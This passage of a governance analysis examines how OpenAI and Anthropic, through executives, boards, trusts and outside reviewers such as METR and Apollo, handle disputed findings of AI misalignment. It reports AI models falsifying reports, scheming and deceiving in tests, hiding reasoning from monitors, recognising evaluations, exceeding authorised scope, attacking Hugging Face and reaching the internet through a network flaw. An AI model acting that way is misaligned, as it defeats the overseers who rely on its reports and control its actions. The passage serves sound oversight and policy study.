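The second objection is that the advisers answer to the chief executive. Leadership chooses the SAG's members and chair, and can decline to renew their terms. The RSO is a member of staff, with no fixed term or protection from dismissal under Anthropic's policy. The best reply is that somebody has to take responsibility for releasing a model, and a committee with a veto might let the chief executive avoid it. Advisers who cannot block a release may also find it easier to give blunt advice. This defence is reasonable, but it works only if someone outside the chief executive's control finds out when he overrules them. Anthropic partly meets that condition by sending the internal comments to the board and the trust. OpenAI's board committee can require information from leadership, which helps if the committee knows what to ask for.

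Insiders also choose what goes into the draft. A drafter can describe the 12 dishonest runs in the test case at length or reduce them to a sentence about "occasional inaccuracies in simulated settings". Both versions would be accurate, but a chief executive who reads only the second would have little reason to worry. Anthropic asks colleagues to comment on the draft, but only those who have seen the transcripts could point out what it omits. The promise to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees covers the final report, which the chief executive and the RSO may already have approved.

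### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 involved AI R&D-4, a threshold in its policy at the time for a model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them.

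On 10 February Anthropic announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to the model's system card, most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. No respondent thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

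A survey of this kind makes good use of insiders' knowledge, since few people know better what a junior researcher at Anthropic does. Its obvious weakness is that the respondents worked for the company that would have to write the affirmative case, and nobody outside could check their answers against the model's performance on the company's internal work.

Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the determination. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that the trigger would have required, so a mistaken determination would have done less harm. This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well, though it depended on a voluntary promise.

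Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the much higher automation threshold that defines "highly capable" models. The new policy also made Risk Reports routine, so the analysis of misalignment no longer depends on a model reaching the old threshold. But insiders who had found that threshold hard to apply were able to remove it with their own board's approval.

Anthropic has continued to adjust the replacement threshold. One way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, now defined as progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over an extended period without significant help from AI, as long as AI plausibly caused much of the doubling. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate constant, because the trend might simply continue.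 The reasoning is defensible and Anthropic published it, but the decision makes the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic is the company that would have to act if it were crossed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it classified as Critical, in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal alignment tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

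The finding concerned what the model tended to do and came from OpenAI's own tests, so the company could have called it an artifact. Instead, it accepted the finding and gave up a planned launch, which is good evidence against the claim that insiders will always find a reason to release.

It is less clear how much OpenAI sacrificed. GPT-6 Astra had been available since September, so the company still had a leading product to sell. It was also under unusual pressure, because its models had attacked Hugging Face in July and another model in training had used a flaw in a network configuration to reach the internet on 20 September. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have carried legal and commercial risks. The finding also came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company might have treated the same result differently if it had come from a critical outside laboratory in a quieter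 month.

The SAG's role in the decision is uncertain. OpenAI wrote in November that such determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, under the oversight of the board's committee. That wording would allow leadership to hold back or release a model without consulting the SAG first.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

An internal decision-maker also needs people to prepare the evidence, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the staff who do this. It set up a Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, then moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025. OpenAI told Obsolete at the time that it had consolidated all governance under its Safety Advisory Group and distributed preparedness work across several teams.

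In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety at OpenAI, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. OpenAI placed the safety department under Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a much earlier say in decisions about model development, product design and launches. That is a benefit, because a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can change very little. The drawback is that the executive who oversees safety now also has research goals to meet.

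On 17 August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share offering. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's duties, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity.

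The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, the work is divided by subject and senior people lead each part, but the accounts differ on whether a team still brings the parts together.

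This matters in practice for misalignment because a model that falsifies its reports could do so in biology, cybersecurity or research on its own successor, and each leader might see only a small problem in one area. Someone has to notice that the problems are the same. Jain or the SAG could do that, but the SAG depends on reports that staff prepare.

### How insiders would handle the falsified reports

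Suppose the outside laboratory in the test case sends its finding to OpenAI, which already treats the model as High in cybersecurity, and an employee puts it in the Safeguards Report. An appendix to OpenAI's framework gives examples of evidence for and against each claim about a misaligned model. For the claim that a model has good values, testers build environments that probe its limits, and deception in those environments is evidence of misalignment. Under that wording, a developer's objection that the scenario was artificial is weak. The objection is stronger for the claim that a model follows instructions, because OpenAI supports that claim with large-scale use or tests "in realistic settings". The examples are illustrative, so the SAG could depart from them in either direction.

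The SAG might never have to decide whether the model is dishonest. If staff propose to check every report against the agent's logs, the SAG can rely on the claim that oversight will catch the model if it misbehaves, find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release. The company would have dealt with part of the danger without settling the question, and leadership could approve the release the same day.

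At Anthropic, the finding would go to the experts who draft the Risk Report. Colleagues would comment on the draft, and a good internal critic would ask about the 88 honest runs. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the overall argument about sabotage was still adequate. If the laboratory sent its finding just after a Risk Report came out, it might wait six months to read their reasons in the next one.

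Of the six tests, insiders do best on access to evidence and speed. They have the skills to rerun the laboratory's experiment with more realistic materials and with cruder ones, but neither company requires anyone trained in interpreting rules to take part when the wording is in dispute. Insiders do worst on independence, because everyone with a formal say at this stage works for the developer or leads it. They are therefore well placed to stop a model and investigate it, but poorly suited to make the final decision when accepting the finding would hurt the company.

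The SAG cannot make binding decisions. The chief executive can bind everyone else in the company, but he can also reverse his own ruling when a deadline approaches, unless the board prevents it.

Anthropic does somewhat better than OpenAI at publishing its reasons. Its Risk Reports must explain how it reached its conclusions and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. They must also discuss whether certain internal deployment decisions made since the last report still appear reasonable. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, in summary or with redactions where it considers them necessary, but it does not promise to publish SAG recommendations that the chief executive rejects.

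## Company boards and trusts

OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies that can check the chief executive. At OpenAI, the main one is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic has its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are separate from the shareholders and elect some of the directors. "Oversight", the usual word for what these bodies do, can mean being told of a decision, reversing it, or making it.

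Suppose that in the case of the falsified reports the chief executive accepts that the model took the scenario for fiction, and releases the model the next day. Directors who are only told about the decision can only complain. Directors who can reverse it can withdraw the model, but they have to notice the problem, agree that it is serious and take away a product that customers are already using. If the release needs the directors' approval, the model stays inside the company until management persuades them, so this is the only arrangement in which a busy or divided board delays the release.

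| Body | Hears of decisions | Can reverse them | Makes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Yes, and can demand reports | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Has an "effective approval right" over safety, of unpublished scope |
| OpenAI's board | Yes | Yes | Not normally |
| Anthropic's board | After approval | No stated procedure | Approves policy changes, and Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with competitors |
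| LTBT | After approval, with regular briefings | No | Approves the same Risk Reports, and the choice of outside reviewers |

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The coalition considered the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's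 charitable mission.

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore act on a finding of misalignment in a model at any capability level, without first deciding that the finding meets a threshold.

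OpenAI also promised a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Taken literally, that would let the SSC make decisions rather than only review them. But Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a September update that OpenAI has neither published the contract nor explained which actions it covers. The right presumably covers releasing a model, but it might not cover dismissing a laboratory's finding about a model already on sale, since the company could argue that it had taken no action.

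On safety and security, OpenAI's directors and the members of the Safety and Security Committee must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule applies to Sam Altman, the chief executive, when he acts as a director. It does not expressly apply to him as a manager, the role in which he would first rule on a finding.

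These powers are wider than those in the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which gives the SSC "visibility" into the process and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but allows only the board to reverse decisions. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had told governments that the SSC could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved, so the framework probably understates the committee's authority. The framework also refers to a single board, although the nonprofit and the company now each have one. OpenAI had not corrected this by September 2026.

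If OpenAI's framework conflicts with its undertakings to the California Attorney General, the undertakings should carry more weight. OpenAI can rewrite its framework alone, but it must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the SSC's authority, and it has agreed that a San Francisco court will hear disputes about the agreement. Only OpenAI and the state are parties to that agreement, so a laboratory that thought the SSC had ignored its finding would probably have to persuade the Attorney General to pursue the matter.

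### The committee's record

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by requesting information or data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

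Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has real influence. When OpenAI restructured, the critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The testimony is some evidence against that claim. It also suggests that releases wait for the SSC's final review, which would bring the committee closer to being the decision-maker than the framework implies.

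Kolter's published remarks do not identify the two models or give the SSC's reasons, and the delays may have been unrelated to misalignment. It is also unclear whether the SSC overruled anyone, since the executives offered no resistance and may have agreed with it. No public case shows the SSC, or Anthropic's board or trust, overruling management on a disputed finding of misalignment.

The Hugging Face attack also raises doubt about whether the committee hears of problems in time. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. The SSC's mandate covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could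 probably have demanded stronger safeguards at any of these points. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

### What Anthropic's board and trust can do

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust don't normally have to approve the report, but both must explicitly do so if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

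The exception makes sense, because almost any developer can point to a rival and say that stopping would achieve nothing. But it does not cover most disputed findings. An executive who calls the 12 falsified reports an artifact needs no approval from the directors or trustees, because that argument doesn't involve competitors. The executive would need approval after admitting that the model is dangerous and arguing that competitors' models are just as bad. Anthropic therefore requires more scrutiny of a candid admission of risk than of a mistaken denial. The policy also does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a "major role", so in practice the people who relied on it will often decide.

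On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust more direct powers. It made regular briefings a formal requirement and let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The review can cover a single section and can be public or private. If the trustees doubted a conclusion that a misalignment finding was an artifact, they could ask for a review of only the pages on sabotage.

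However, neither the request nor the review suspends the decision, and Anthropic has not promised to follow the reviewers' advice. Anthropic plans to send a report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. This timing limits the review's value, because the model may have been in use inside the company, or on sale, for some time by then. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, which would make the reviews much more useful.

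The trust's new powers are also less secure than the SSC's. They come from a voluntary policy that the board can change "in consultation with" the trust, so the directors could remove them over the trustees' objections. The trust's power to elect directors comes instead from the company's governance arrangements.

### Influence through the board

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trust's only formal power was to elect and replace directors, and its share of seats was due to rise to a majority of the board. This gives the trustees indirect influence over a disputed finding. They choose directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and he helps decide whether the finding counts. A chief executive who expects the trustees to choose most of his board has a reason to listen to them even if they never use that power.

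Appointing directors is a slow way for trustees to settle a particular dispute. A director does not have to vote as the trustees wish, and replacing one over 12 falsified reports would be an extreme step. By the time a new director had joined and persuaded colleagues to act, the developer might have moved on to another model.

Directors also need the staff to accept their decision. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, but he returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Courthouse News reported that former directors said in depositions for the Musk trial that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. A board could still prevail with a narrower order, such as a two-week delay for more tests, because it gives employees far less reason to revolt than the dismissal of their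 chief executive. Kolter reported no resistance to such orders.

### Criticism of the trust

In the LTBT's early years, critics complained that it did very little. At one point it had chosen only one director, although it was entitled to choose three of the five, and it had shrunk from five trustees to three, none of whom had technical expertise in AI. One of the original five, Alignment Research Center founder Paul Christiano, had that expertise. The powers added in 2026 partly address the lack of expertise. Trustees who cannot judge an experiment themselves can request a review by people who can, though they must still recognise that a report needs one. Anthropic requires reviewers to know how evaluations of a model's capabilities and tendencies can mislead.

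Critics also object that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can amend the trust arrangement. A defender can reasonably see this as a failsafe, since trustees who answered to nobody could also do harm. How much protection the trust has is hard to judge without knowing how large the supermajority must be, and critics could find no public figure.

The most serious objection concerns the directors' legal duties. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that even the directors chosen by the trust owe duties to the shareholders. On one reading of his remarks, these directors could not dismiss the chief executive for safety reasons if this would badly reduce profits. If so, electing a majority of the board would give the trustees little control in the cases where acting safely would reduce profits most.

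That reading is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose. One critic who raised the problem thought the board would win in court if it could show that it had properly considered the shareholders and decided that the public interest outweighed their loss. Even so, Anthropic's directors have to weigh the two, whereas under OpenAI's undertakings, directors must leave shareholders' money out of safety decisions.

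### How independent these bodies are

The trustees have the better claim to independence because of how they are chosen. They serve one-year terms, and the trustees themselves re-elect members or elect their successors, so Anthropic's chief executive cannot refuse to renew a trustee he finds difficult. But a self-selecting group can become narrow in outlook, and one early objection was that the first trustees came largely from the network around a single philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy.

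OpenAI's committee has become more independent of management since 2024. Its original members included Altman and several senior employees, according to Obsolete, but Altman had left it by the time OpenAI announced Kolter as chair in September 2024. As of September 2026, however, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so any other director on the committee was helping to run the business whose releases it reviews. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, argued that the overlap between the two boards also undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors.

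OpenAI has promised to reduce the overlap between its nonprofit and company boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recorded a commitment to have, within a year, at least two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, including the SSC's chair. About a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named the second. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The foundation also has a financial interest, because its stake, by then worth nearly $200 billion, could lose value if a model were released late. The rule that only the mission counts should keep directors from considering these interests, but it is hard to check what they considered.

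Both bodies depend on management for information. The California Attorney General secured Kolter's right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and to receive any safety information the board receives. These rights do not help him if executives do not tell the board about a problem or do not know about it themselves. Anthropic's trustees at least see the internal criticisms of each Risk Report, but only after management has approved the report.

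Neither body is known to have investigators of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping the SSC, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Under the undertakings, the company must lend the nonprofit whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The SSC could therefore demand that the company lend it researchers to rerun a disputed test, but those researchers would still be company employees checking their own managers' decision. Anthropic's policy provides the trust with briefings but does not mention staff.

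### The falsified reports before the SSC and the trust

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive accepts the view that the finding is an artifact of the test and wants to release the model. Neither company's safety framework gives the outside laboratory a way to put its finding before the directors or trustees, so it would have to write to Kolter, with no assurance that he would take the matter up. If he did, the SSC could order a rerun with more realistic materials and hold back the model until the results were in. It could also require the automatic log checks, so that part-time directors would not have to rule on what the model believed.

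At Anthropic, if a colleague asked about the 88 honest runs in a comment on the Risk Report, the trustees could request an outside review of that part of the argument, but they could not restrict the model in the meantime. The board could use its general authority over the company to instruct the chief executive to restrict the model, but Anthropic's policy has no procedure for this and never requires the directors to consider it.

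Of the six tests, the SSC does best on the power to bind. It can stop a release, and Kolter's evidence suggests that it has done so quickly enough to matter. The trust can force an inquiry but normally cannot force a result. Both have a right to information that outside critics lack, but they would need other people to read thousands of transcripts for them. Their competence depends on the dispute. Directors might have handled the argument over "in conjunction with" well, but they would have to rely on researchers again in a dispute about why a model lied. Both are more independent than the chief executive's own advisers, the trust because of how its members are chosen and the SSC because of its duty to ignore profit.

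Both companies do badly at publishing reasons. OpenAI has not explained the two delays that Kolter described, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the trustees' opinion of a Risk Report or their reasons for not requesting a review. OpenAI's undertakings require it to publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, the first of which was due around the end of October 2026, but they do not require the report to cover the SSC's decisions. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to disclose when and how the SSC had required safeguards or delayed a model.

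## Outside reviewers who publish their disagreement

Anthropic began inviting outsiders to review its risk assessments before its trustees could request a review. The reviewer has usually been METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Such a reviewer reads the developer's argument, often along with evidence the public cannot see, and publishes an opinion on it. It cannot delay a release or add a safeguard, so its influence comes from being able to write, under its own name, that the developer's reasoning does not work.

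### The procedure in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required outside review only in certain circumstances, which the company said at the time none of its models yet met. Otherwise, it promised to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review. The blogger thezvi quoted that phrase in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not requested one for the August 2026 Risk Report, so METR's reviews of that report appear to have been Anthropic's choice.

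Anthropic gives the reviewer the Risk Report with few or no redactions and asks for comments within 30 days. The reviewer must address four topics, including where it disagrees. METR's first review had sections on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, where METR disagreed, and what would reduce the risk. Requiring a section on disagreement helps because a reviewer that depends on the company's goodwill might otherwise scatter its objections among polite suggestions.

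The reviewer's opinion is not binding, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can keep their decision even if the reviewer disagrees. Anthropic can also keep sensitive material out of the published review. The terms for withholding material have varied, and they matter because a company that could quietly delete criticism would get credit for being reviewed without facing that criticism in public.

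### The pilot review and hidden reasoning

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's sabotage assessments in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for obligations that might apply to future models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, then gave it more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

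METR disputed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Monitors can read what a model writes while it works, so a record with no signs of misbehavior is reassuring if the model cannot plan anything complicated without writing it down. METR objected that Anthropic had not specified which tasks it meant. It also thought the claim did not hold for simple reasoning about misaligned goals, or for a model's recognition that it was being tested. Anthropic's conclusions about the model's tendencies and the reliability of monitoring might therefore be overconfident.

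A model needs very little reasoning to claim that it ran a check it had skipped, as in the test case's 12 falsified reports. A monitor that reliably catches elaborate plots could still miss such a claim, because the transcript may contain no plan.

METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

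Both organisations revised their documents several times during the process, so the final versions don't show all of METR's influence. METR also checked the redactions, which it could do only because it had seen more than the public version, and found them justified on balance and accurately marked.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

On 12 March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. One assessed the report as it stood on 11 February, and the other assessed a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought further analysis would improve the report in some places.

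METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the March version, and promised another review if the published changes materially affected its opinions. Publishing both reviews was a good decision because readers can compare the versions and see what the developer believed was good enough before anyone outside checked it. If a reviewer comments only on the final draft, the developer can fix the faults without readers learning that it first published a weaker argument.

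METR's review also lacked relevant evidence about the model's behaviour, which Anthropic did not have at the time either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, five months after the review. METR had recommended improvements to incident tracking in the pilot review, but it is uncertain whether they would have caught this case. The incident does not prove that the assessment of sabotage risk was wrong.

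### The May review of automated research

METR's sharpest published criticism concerned a different danger, that of AI models automating research and development in any field. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way. On 8 May METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

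Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error was small, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and readers of a summary would have been unlikely to spot it.

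A deeper objection was that Anthropic had mostly considered full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. A model that cannot replace any researcher may still help each of them do far more, and asking staff whether the model could do a colleague's job would not reveal this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons Anthropic had not given. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. But by then Opus 4.6 had been available for some time, METR's own tests had shown that it could not do research in key domains, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them.

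This distinction is useful for disputed findings because a developer can be right about a model but have a bad argument. The developer may then reuse that argument for a stronger model, for which the conclusion is false. A reviewer that only endorses or rejects the overall risk level would not warn anyone about the bad argument.

Anthropic then revised the report. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR advised readers to consult the original review because it covered the report as METR first received it.

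### The October review of misalignment

The review closest to the subject of disputed findings is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. It examined Anthropic's case that misaligned behaviour by its models was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic had concentrated on Claude Mythos 5 and another model, which it called Model 2.

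In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do harm without being noticed.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that is severe but appears only in certain contexts is low.
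5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment into a model is low.

A finding can affect this argument at several points. If Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 falsifies reports, the behaviour becomes known misalignment and the dispute is over how much harm it could do. If Anthropic calls the falsified reports an artifact, it can leave them out of the second claim. The reports might still matter to the fourth claim, because a model that lies in one artificial company may also lie in a real situation that testers have not tried. Outside reviewers could insist on that connection even if they could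 not determine what the model believed during the test.

The third claim depends on four kinds of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says that each kind of evidence alone makes hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can combine into a strong case if they would not all fail for the same reason. But a model that recognises tests could undermine the alignment results, and if earlier models recognised tests too, Anthropic's experience with them would be less reassuring. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

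Anthropic's risk rating did not follow directly from the eight claims either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its misalignment rating because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It was right to be cautious, since its models had just surprised it. But it changed the rating using its own judgement rather than any step of the argument, so it is hard for a reviewer to work out how much the next finding should change the rating.

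In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the Risk Report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. This is the same combination of criticism and agreement as in May, this time on misalignment.

The weight METR's agreement deserves depends on what its reviewers saw. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but they had to take that description on good faith because they had no transcripts to compare it with. If a drafter had summarized the 12 falsified reports as inaccuracies in simulations, the reviewers would have seen only that summary.

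Anthropic gave Mythos 5 much more access than the human reviewers when it asked the model to review the report. The Next Web reported that an instance of the model could use internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase. An AI reviewer can read far more than three people can and may well find real errors. But Mythos 5 is one of the models whose trustworthiness is in question, so its opinion cannot replace an outsider's. It would have made more sense to give the human reviewers at least the same material.

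Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After feedback from the company, METR made minor changes to its wording and method but kept all its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, but they are bad terms, because a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress a review may soften it in advance, perhaps without realising. The reviewers expected different terms in future, because Anthropic had agreed to these terms before it announced wider access for independent evaluators.

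### The November review and the acceleration threshold

Two weeks later METR published a review based on far more evidence. It covered the August report's section on automated research and was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Four METR researchers took part, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees.

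METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about the threshold, much as critics and OpenAI had disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

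The larger investigation estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In May, it had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the formal review. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. If she is right, Anthropic's commitments to delay could apply, and the company itself would decide whether the commitments' conditions about competitors were met.

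Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day METR published, in a public post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted many of METR's conclusions, said the reviewers had complete independence in reaching them, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy. It seems unlikely that the company would have promised this so quickly in reply to a blogger who had seen none of the data.

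Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended significantly on them, a clear improvement on the veto in October. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is better because METR does not profit from the models, but critics quoted by Mother Jones were reasonable to say that too much was missing.

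### Apollo's advice against a release

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the Claude Opus 4 system card that Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot of the model and advised against deploying it, either inside the company or outside. Apollo had found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates in situations where deception would help it achieve its goal.

Anthropic replied that the snapshot had too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing directions a model receives before a conversation), and that the company had since mitigated the problem. It also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were extreme. Apollo thought the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice.

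In its first answer, Anthropic conceded that the behaviour was real and offered a remedy, while its second answer was partly that the finding was an artifact of the test. The remedy is easier to check, since Apollo could run the same scenarios on the repaired model and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic released a later version, so it did not exactly defy Apollo's advice. But it decided for itself that the repair was good enough, and Apollo had no say in that decision.

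Apollo's case also shows that a reviewer's objection applies to a particular version of a model. Developers change models quickly, so a recommendation about one version may be out of date by the time the public reads it, and the developer will usually be the first to claim that it is.

### Investigating incidents

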